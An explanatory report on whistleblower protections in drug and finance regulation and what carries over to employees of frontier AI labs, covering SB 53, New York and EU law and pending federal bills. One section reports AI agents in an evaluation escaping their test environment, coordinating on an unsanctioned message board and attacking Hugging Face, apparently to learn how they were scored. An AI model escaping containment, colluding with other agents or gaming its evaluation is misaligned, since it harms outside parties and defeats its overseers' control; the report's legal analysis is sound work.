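# Whistleblowing and employee pressure in drug and finance regulation, and what carries over to AI labs

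## The two industries, the AI labs and what employees have asked for

Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Employees of drug companies and banks have long exposed faked test data, illegal marketing and false accounts. The US Congress has passed laws that forbid employers to punish whistleblowers and that sometimes entitle them to a share of what the government recovers. Since 2024, employees of the companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked for similar protection. They have also asked for things that whistleblower law does not offer, such as a say over who may buy the technology.

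### Whistleblowing and worker contestation

Dinesh Thakur was a director at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, when a superior asked him in 2004 to check the data behind the company's applications to regulators. He found that Ranbaxy had made up much of it. He resigned, wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the American market, and in 2007 sued on the government's behalf. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes and the company agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million. This is a simple case of whistleblowing, because the records were false, a rule prohibited falsifying them, and an agency was responsible for enforcing that rule.

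Worker contestation, by contrast, covers employees' attempts, alone or together, to change an employer's decision, whether or not the decision breaks any law. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon while he worked at its AI laboratory. He tried to make signing harder from inside the company, argued the case to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch, and proposed a framework that the company never evaluated. Google quietly signed anyway. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner complained that powerful people had dropped their ethical promises under pressure, but no agency enforces promises of that kind.

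An employee can move quickly from pressuring an employer to whistleblowing. An engineer who tells management that a release date is reckless is contesting a decision. If the same engineer then learns that the company gave a regulator false test results to keep the date, reporting that is whistleblowing. Most legal protection against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm because of a report) begins only at that point. US labour law also protects some joint action by employees, but mainly over pay and working conditions.

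### How regulators supervise drugs and banks

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and added proof of effectiveness in 1962. A company first asks permission to test the drug on humans, then runs trials, usually in three phases of growing size, and submits the results to FDA reviewers, who can refuse approval. Inspectors visit the factories and read the production records. Once the drug is on sale, the company has 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if later evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective.

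Banks are regulated differently. A bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate, from a federal or state authority. Examiners then review its loans, capital and controls, typically every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks they work all year round in teams. They can order a bank to end a practice, fine it or remove its officers. Banks with publicly traded shares must also publish yearly accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, pursues those who falsify them.

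Both systems miss problems, sometimes for years. But they produce many records, many of them signed, and government officials have a duty to read them. An employee who finds a forged batch record or a hidden loss can point to a document, the rule it breaks and the office that enforces that rule.

### The few binding rules on AI labs

An employee of an AI lab has much less regulation to point to. No American authority licenses the labs or approves their models. Even California, which has the most developed rules of any state, sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

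Three states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it yearly. According to Brookings, a developer must also publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments before releasing a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within a day if the public is in imminent danger. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which legislators amended the next March to match California's law more closely. Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It contains the closest equivalent in American AI law to a bank's outside audit. The accounting firm KPMG notes that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit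 every year.

SB 53's penalties are small, capped at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ranbaxy paid $500 million. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Meanwhile, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate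 frontier AI.

California could soon have a power over AI labs similar to the FDA's power to pull a drug. On 18 November 2026 the state published a report, commissioned by its governor, which recommends that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and that independent monitors work inside the labs. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect has said he will take the recommendations to the legislature in January. The shutdown power is still only a proposal, as are the bills before Congress.

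The case for light regulation is a serious one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 on the grounds that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late leave people exposed, so the state should first make companies disclose what they do and then check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But California can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework, so the rules an employee might report the company for breaking are largely ones the company wrote, and a company that fears such reports has a reason to keep its framework vague.

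### Three US laws and the scandals behind them

The oldest American whistleblower law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863, during the Civil War, because contractors were cheating the Union army. It let a private person sue a fraudster on the government's behalf and keep half of the proceeds. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. In 1943 Congress cut the reward and barred suits that relied on information the government already had, and few people sued after that. Congress rebuilt the law in 1986, after the defence scandals of that decade. Those who defraud the government now owe three times its loss plus penalties, the person who sues generally receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery, and employers may not retaliate. The law became one of the main ways to pursue drug companies because public health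 programmes pay for so many prescriptions.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounting. In August 2001 a vice president, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman in writing that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Within days an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Act prohibits public companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud and certain other frauds, and it requires the board's audit committee to keep a channel open for anonymous complaints about accounting.

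Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis and the exposure of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. An outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, had repeatedly reported Madoff to the SEC over most of a decade, with no result. Dodd-Frank set up paid whistleblower programmes at the SEC and the commodities regulator. A person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to about 444 people by mid-2025.

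All three laws followed large financial losses, and their protections centre on fraud. They do little for an employee who sees a danger that doesn't involve fraud.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees made that complaint publicly on 4 June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it or lose vested equity. Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign openly. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell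 endorsed the letter.

The signatories argue that AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders do not. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop those employees from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections do not solve this, the signatories write, because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worry the signatories "are not yet regulated".

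Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. Writing before SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal recourse, because it was unclear whether the company had broken any law.

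The letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
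4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the boldest, because US whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect reports to the government or to management, and an employee who gives confidential documents to a newspaper usually takes a large legal risk. The signatories therefore said that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor and present the theft as a warning.

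The letter was not binding, but lawmakers took up its argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, named whistleblower protection as a key tool for transparency, and SB 53 then protected some warnings of catastrophic danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go further. Its sponsor, Charles Grassley, also led the 1986 overhaul of the False Claims Act.

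### What employees have asked for since

Freedom to speak remains the most persistent demand. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid and unsure what they were allowed to do. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to embed independent auditors with access like an employee's. Large banks already have a roughly similar arrangement with their resident examiners.

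Other demands concern what the companies do with the technology and how fast they build it. Turner wanted Google to refuse a military contract, and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind over such contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. These people are contesting decisions or asking the government to make them. A law against retaliation could protect employees who speak up, but it would not give them a vote on a contract or a training run.

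### When a mechanism carries over

Thakur's report worked because four conditions were in place. A rule prohibited drug makers from submitting invented data. A regulator, the FDA, could inspect the factories and keep the pills out of the country. Public health programmes had paid for the drugs, so there was money to recover and a share to offer him. And investigators could prove the wrongdoing by comparing the company's records with what its laboratories had done. A mechanism from drugs or finance carries over to an AI lab only if the conditions that made it work there also exist for AI. Not every mechanism needs all four conditions. For example, a ban on retaliation can work without money to recover, though a reward cannot.

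Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law-review article, argues that whistleblowers could help break the secrecy around algorithms, since legislators were reluctant to regulate them. Katyal's example is Christopher Wylie, who revealed in 2018 how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. His account set off federal inquiries. Facebook had no AI statute to break, but Wylie's information had force because the company was already under a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

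Suppose an employee of a large AI developer discovers that the company has falsified the risk results in a transparency report under SB 53. The law prohibits this, and California's attorney general can enforce it. But the fine is capped at $1 million, the government has lost no money to recover, and the harm the report should have warned of may not have happened yet.

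## Deciding whether a concern is legally protected

Almost every whistleblower law protects an employee who reports that the employer has broken the law. Only some protect an employee who warns about a danger that no rule prohibits, and none protects an employee simply for objecting to a lawful decision. So an employee with a concern has to work out early whether the matter is illegal, dangerous but legal, or only objectionable.

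Whether a concern is legally protected often depends on what the company has written or said. Suppose a lab cuts its safety testing of a new model from six weeks to one. If an engineer only thinks this is unwise, the concern is a disagreement about judgment. If the engineer learns that the shortened tests missed the model's ability to help design a pathogen, the concern is about a danger. If the lab's published safety framework promised six weeks of tests, or an executive told investors that the tests were complete, the lab may have broken the law. It helps to read the framework and the company's public statements before raising the concern with anyone.

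Courts can treat a sincere warning as a difference of opinion. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician at Ortho Pharmaceutical, refused to keep developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants and old people because she feared its high saccharin content might cause cancer. She resigned after a dispute with her managers, and sued. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against her. The judges considered the dispute a difference of medical opinion, and noted that Ortho could not test the drug on people without the FDA's permission. An AI lab could also call a researcher's warning a difference of opinion, but it could not argue that a regulator would check the product before anyone used it.

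### What reasonable belief requires

Most whistleblower laws require only that an employee reasonably believe the concern, even if it turns out to be wrong. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances.

A case about drug trials shaped how this test works under Sarbanes-Oxley. Two employees of Parexel, which runs trials for drug makers, reported that colleagues had entered false data in trial records, and said the company retaliated. A judge dismissed their complaint because they had not reported a fraud on shareholders. The Labor Department's review board reversed the dismissal in 2011. It held that employees need not prove each element of a fraud, or wait for it to happen, to be protected.

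A court would compare an AI researcher with other researchers. A safety specialist who ran an evaluation can show good grounds for a concern more easily than a colleague in sales who heard about the results. But the court may expect the specialist to notice flaws in the test that the colleague would miss.

### What the drug and finance laws cover

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, of violations of SEC rules, and of violations of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. It protects an employee who reports that a public company hid an alarming test result from its investors, but not one who reports the same result when the company hid nothing.

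The Act covers public companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Google DeepMind's American staff have this protection through Alphabet, its publicly traded parent. Employees of a lab without public shares can use Dodd-Frank, which also applies to private employers, but since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling it has protected only people who report a securities violation to the SEC.

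The False Claims Act requires a false claim for government money, and poor safety alone does not make a claim false. Barry Rostholder, a pharmacist, sued a company that had repackaged penicillin in the same building as other medicines, which broke FDA rules meant to protect people with allergies. A federal appeals court rejected his suit in 2014 because Medicare and Medicaid pay for approved drugs whether or not the packager has followed those rules, so the bills were not false. A lab that ignored its own safety framework while selling a model to a federal agency would probably not owe anything under the Act either, unless it had misled the agency about the framework and the agency considered this serious enough to withhold payment.

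Federal whistleblower law has a more general gap in drug safety. In 2011, after contaminated peanut products killed nine people in 2008 and 2009, Congress passed a law protecting food workers who report violations of food safety rules (21 U.S.C. 399d). It covers companies that make, pack, transport or import food, but not drug makers, although the FDA regulates both industries. A drug company employee who believes a medicine is unsafe usually has to show that someone committed fraud, or rely on state law.

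### Laws that protect warnings of danger

Federal civil servants have stronger protection because they may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were endangering the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected her statement about one highway, where accidents had increased and two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four.

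She had named a place, a shortfall and a consequence. Similarly, an employee at an AI lab would do better to report that a particular model gave working instructions for an attack in 30 of 100 trials and is due for release next month than to report that the company is moving too fast.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which contains this standard, covers only government employees, and that laws for private employees generally concern specific kinds of wrongdoing. But bank employees have the broader protection when they report to a federal banking agency or the US Attorney General (12 U.S.C. 1831j). Employees of federal contractors also have it, under 10 U.S.C. 4701 for defence contracts and 41 U.S.C. 4712 for most others.

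The contractor laws could matter a good deal at the labs, several of which sell to the federal government. Congress has considered closing gaps in these laws. According to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, a Senate bill would extend the protections to members of the intelligence community and to employees who refuse an unlawful order. The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* shows the House taking up a bill for cases in which a federal employee orders the reprisal.

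### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects more employees for reporting a violation than for reporting a danger.

Any employee may report a violation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency or a manager that the employer has broken the law. SB 53 created new violations that employees of AI companies can report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several, including a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

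Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no rule. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This person needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

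- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, property damage of more than $1 billion can make a risk catastrophic, but the employee must also believe that the risk endangers public health or safety. A company could argue that a purely financial disaster does not meet that second condition.

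It is also unclear who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI notes that critical safety incidents include the harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so on a broad reading anyone in information security is responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident. On a narrow reading, the definition might cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. Independent contractors generally fall outside both this section and section 1102.5, even though labs often hire them to test models.

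Ganz and Koch point out that safety researchers report risks as part of their normal work, so an employer may argue that a report was just part of the job and not whistleblowing. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument by protecting a disclosure whether or not it is part of the employee's duties. The new section for covered employees, as FindLaw prints it, has no such phrase. If a court accepted the employer's argument, the new section would have little effect, since it applies only to people whose job involves these risks.

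### The argument over SB 53's threshold

Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported in the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for SB 53's protections. Luskin (2025), *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law's definitions unprecedented and predicts long litigation over its many qualifications. Luskin notes that Dodd-Frank sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

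The Institute for Law & AI gives examples of how the threshold would work. A risk of 49 deaths does not meet it. A risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not meet it either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however large. So a covered employee who warned that criminals could use a model to shut down dozens of hospitals might have no protection under the danger provision. The institute worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate such risks with confidence.

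Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that a foreseeable and material risk exists, so Luskin somewhat overstates the burden in writing that they would have to show one. But an employee deciding whether to risk a career still has to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened.

There is a case for a narrow law. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that people responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are often best placed to judge the risks, so their reports may be better informed. A high threshold also keeps ordinary product disputes out of court and spares the attorney general's office, which needs outside expertise to assess AI risks, from sorting through them. The threshold matches the risks that SB 53 requires large developers to manage in their frameworks.

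These are good reasons to limit what a company must report to the state or what officials must investigate, but weaker reasons to let a company fire someone for warning an agency about a danger that could kill 30 people. The state could protect everyone who reasonably warns of a serious danger and still investigate only the worst dangers.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected employees who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law covers current and former employees and many individual contractors, in every industry. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

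The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the California and Illinois laws, but not New York's RAISE Act, as having whistleblower provisions similar to those in a federal draft. New York employees can rely on section 740 instead. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a breach of it will be a violation of law that an employee can report under section 740.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of many EU laws, including breaches they reasonably expect to happen. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive has no general protection for warnings of danger, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that knows its model is dangerous and does nothing may be breaking that rule,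 so an employee can report it for a breach even though the same conduct might be legal in the United States. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also covers whistleblower protections.

The directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would struggle to use it. It does not apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger.

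### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a whistleblower law for AI employees. The broadest proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the industry who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. It would cover reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and cases in which a company did not "appropriately respond" when its AI posed a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety.

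Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. With those words in place, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it, and the company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. They also want the bill to cover violations of state law, because most American rules on frontier AI come from the states, and to protect people who work for outside evaluation organisations. A researcher who tests a lab's model under a partnership is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, and so would have no protection if the lab retaliated.

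Chris Coons and the bill's sponsor, Charles Grassley, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment will become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass. Employees should not rely on it until they can find it in a signed act. The separate bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

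The other federal proposals are weaker on this point. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer of 2026, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In July its sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety reports, audits and incident reports, but they left out the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis published by the Canary Institute, points out that this is odd. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new Commerce Department official (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An employee could use this route, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. The official would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the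 public.

The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Act's limits on state rules target laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the Act displaced SB 53's transparency duties, Californian employees could still rely on section 1102.5 when reporting violations of the new federal duties. It is less clear whether SB 53's separate protection for covered employees would survive. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that Congress should never trade federal whistleblower protections for limits on state law. The FRONTIER Act would impose such limits without providing those protections. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July.

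### Four concerns under each law

The table assumes that the employee has good evidence and reports it to someone whom the law names, such as a regulator.

| Law | False safety claim to investors | Skipped step in a published safety framework | Dangerous ability that breaks no rule | Objection to a military contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, at a public company or its contractor | Only if the company misled shareholders about it | No | No |
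| False Claims Act | Only if the claim also helped to obtain government money | Only if the company misled a government customer about it | No | Only if the company is defrauding the government |
| Federal contractor laws | Only if it breaks a law or rule related to a federal contract | Only if it breaks such a rule or creates a substantial danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only for illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger |
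| California, including SB 53 | Yes, for any employee | Yes, for any employee of a large developer | Only for a covered employee, and only above the threshold | No, if the contract is lawful |
| New York | Yes | From 1 January 2027; before then, only if it breaks another law or creates a substantial danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only if it breaks a law or creates a substantial danger |
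| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Probably, as a federal violation connected with AI | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a danger unaddressed | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Only on the same grounds |
| EU directive | Yes, if it breaks EU financial rules | Yes, if the AI Act required the step | Only if ignoring the danger breaches the AI Act | No, if the system is purely military |

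Before SB 53 took effect, a lab could usually skip a step in its published framework without breaking any law on AI.

Turner, who fought Google's Pentagon deal, had the concern in the last column. SB 53 expressly excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military use. To be legally protected, an employee in Turner's position would need something more specific than moral opposition, such as evidence that the company had given the Pentagon false test results.

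### An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

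Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Suppose a security engineer in San Francisco noticed in June that the agents could reach the open internet, and warned California's attorney general.

The engineer's best argument would be that OpenAI was already breaking the law. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from its internal use of models. If OpenAI promised a form of containment in its framework and the evaluation lacked it, any employee could report the failure under section 1102.5 without having to predict a disaster. The argument would be much weaker if the framework was vague about containment.

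Otherwise the engineer would have to rely on SB 53's danger provision. A security engineer probably counts as a covered employee, and the statute lists both autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from control. The difficulty is the size of the expected harm. Agents stealing test answers from a website would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Agents planting malicious code in files that thousands of companies download could more plausibly cause that much. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The engineer would still have to explain how such an attack endangered public health or safety, for example by disabling hospitals.

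In New York the engineer would not have to meet the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but would face the same question about public safety. The federal contractor laws might also help, because in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI's public-sector subsidiary an agreement worth up to $200 million. An engineer who told an inspector general or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger could claim protection under these laws. OpenAI might reply that the engineer worked for a different company in the group, or that the laws do not cover this kind of agreement. The EU directive would have been little use even to an employee in Europe relying on the AI Act, because in June it did not yet apply to breaches of that Act.

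Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the engineer's protection would depend largely on what OpenAI did after learning of the problem. If the engineer had told a manager and nothing had changed, the company would have failed to respond to a danger. If it had begun a slow or partial repair, it could argue that its response was appropriate and that the engineer had no protection.

If an employee reported the break-in afterwards, OpenAI could also argue that it was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and so that the company had no duty to tell the state. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model was deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would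 remove the injury requirement, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reads it as making any escape from a test environment reportable within 72 hours. After the break-in, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for it to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

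## Reporting inside the company

Most employees who find something wrong tell someone at work before they tell a regulator. About three-quarters of the people who have won SEC whistleblower awards first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. Companies receive these reports through internal channels, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee. When a channel works, it is usually the fastest way to fix a problem, because the company can stop what it is doing without waiting for an agency to investigate.

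The law doesn't always protect employees who report internally. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reports to a manager, but Dodd-Frank does not protect one who has told only the company.

### From the first report to the board

Suppose an evaluator at an AI lab discovers that a colleague deleted failed runs from a safety test. The evaluator can tell a manager, write to the compliance office or call the hotline. Many companies pay an outside firm to run the hotline so that no colleague recognises the caller's voice. The operator writes up the report and gives the caller a case number. The caller can later use that number to read the investigators' questions and answer them anonymously.

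An anonymous report doesn't always hide who made it. If only four people could have seen the deleted runs, managers can guess which of them reported it. Anonymity may also make it harder for an employee to prove retaliation later, because the company can say it didn't know who made the report. With a confidential report, the investigators know the employee's name and promise to protect it. This makes follow-up easier but requires more trust from the employee.

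Someone then assigns the case, usually to compliance, human resources, security or the legal department. Company lawyers work for the company and may advise it against the employee if the dispute goes to court. The investigator collects documents, interviews witnesses and reports to a manager, who decides what to do. The employee often hears only that the case is closed, partly because the company keeps disciplinary matters private. Boards typically hear about the most serious cases immediately and get a quarterly summary of the rest.

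### What finance requires

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committee of every listed American company to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously, but the SEC left companies to design the procedures themselves. The committee's members must be independent directors, and they can hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. This lets an employee bypass a dishonest finance director. But the duty covers only accounting and auditing, so most warnings about the safety of an AI model fall outside it.

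British rules require large banks and insurers to accept a wider range of concerns through their internal channels, including breaches of the firm's own policies and conduct likely to damage its reputation. Since 2016, these firms have also had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, who oversees the independence and effectiveness of the whistleblowing arrangements but doesn't have to handle individual cases. The board must receive a report on the arrangements at least once a year, and the firm must tell the regulator if it loses an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower.

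An AI lab could appoint a whistleblowers' champion immediately, but it would find it harder to copy the regulator, which can ask the champion what happened to a particular report and can penalise a senior manager who interferes.

### Hotlines and compliance officers in drug companies

In 2003 the inspector general of the US health department published compliance guidance for drug makers. It recommends a hotline that accepts anonymous calls and a compliance officer with direct access to the chief executive and the board. It also advises against placing that officer under the general counsel or the head of finance, because both have other interests to defend.

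The guidance is voluntary, but a company that settles a fraud case often has to sign a corporate integrity agreement that makes similar arrangements binding, typically for five years. The compliance officer must log every report, the status of the inquiry and any corrective action, and the government can ask to see the log.

Pfizer signed a corporate integrity agreement in 2004 after illegally marketing the epilepsy drug Neurontin. In 2009 it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal promotion of other drugs, some of which continued while the 2004 agreement was in force. Pfizer had a hotline and a compliance officer throughout those years. Its new integrity agreement in 2009 also barred the company from placing the compliance officer under its general counsel.

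### Evidence on whether hotlines work

In 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the largest study of internal reports. They obtained records of more than a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies, and compared how much employees at American public companies used the system with what later happened to those companies. A company where use was one standard deviation above the average, roughly the top sixth, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

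The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because employees who trust their managers may report more, and trustworthy managers may also break fewer laws. But the result counts against the common assumption that a company with many complaints is in a bad state, and directors of a large company should worry more if it has almost none.

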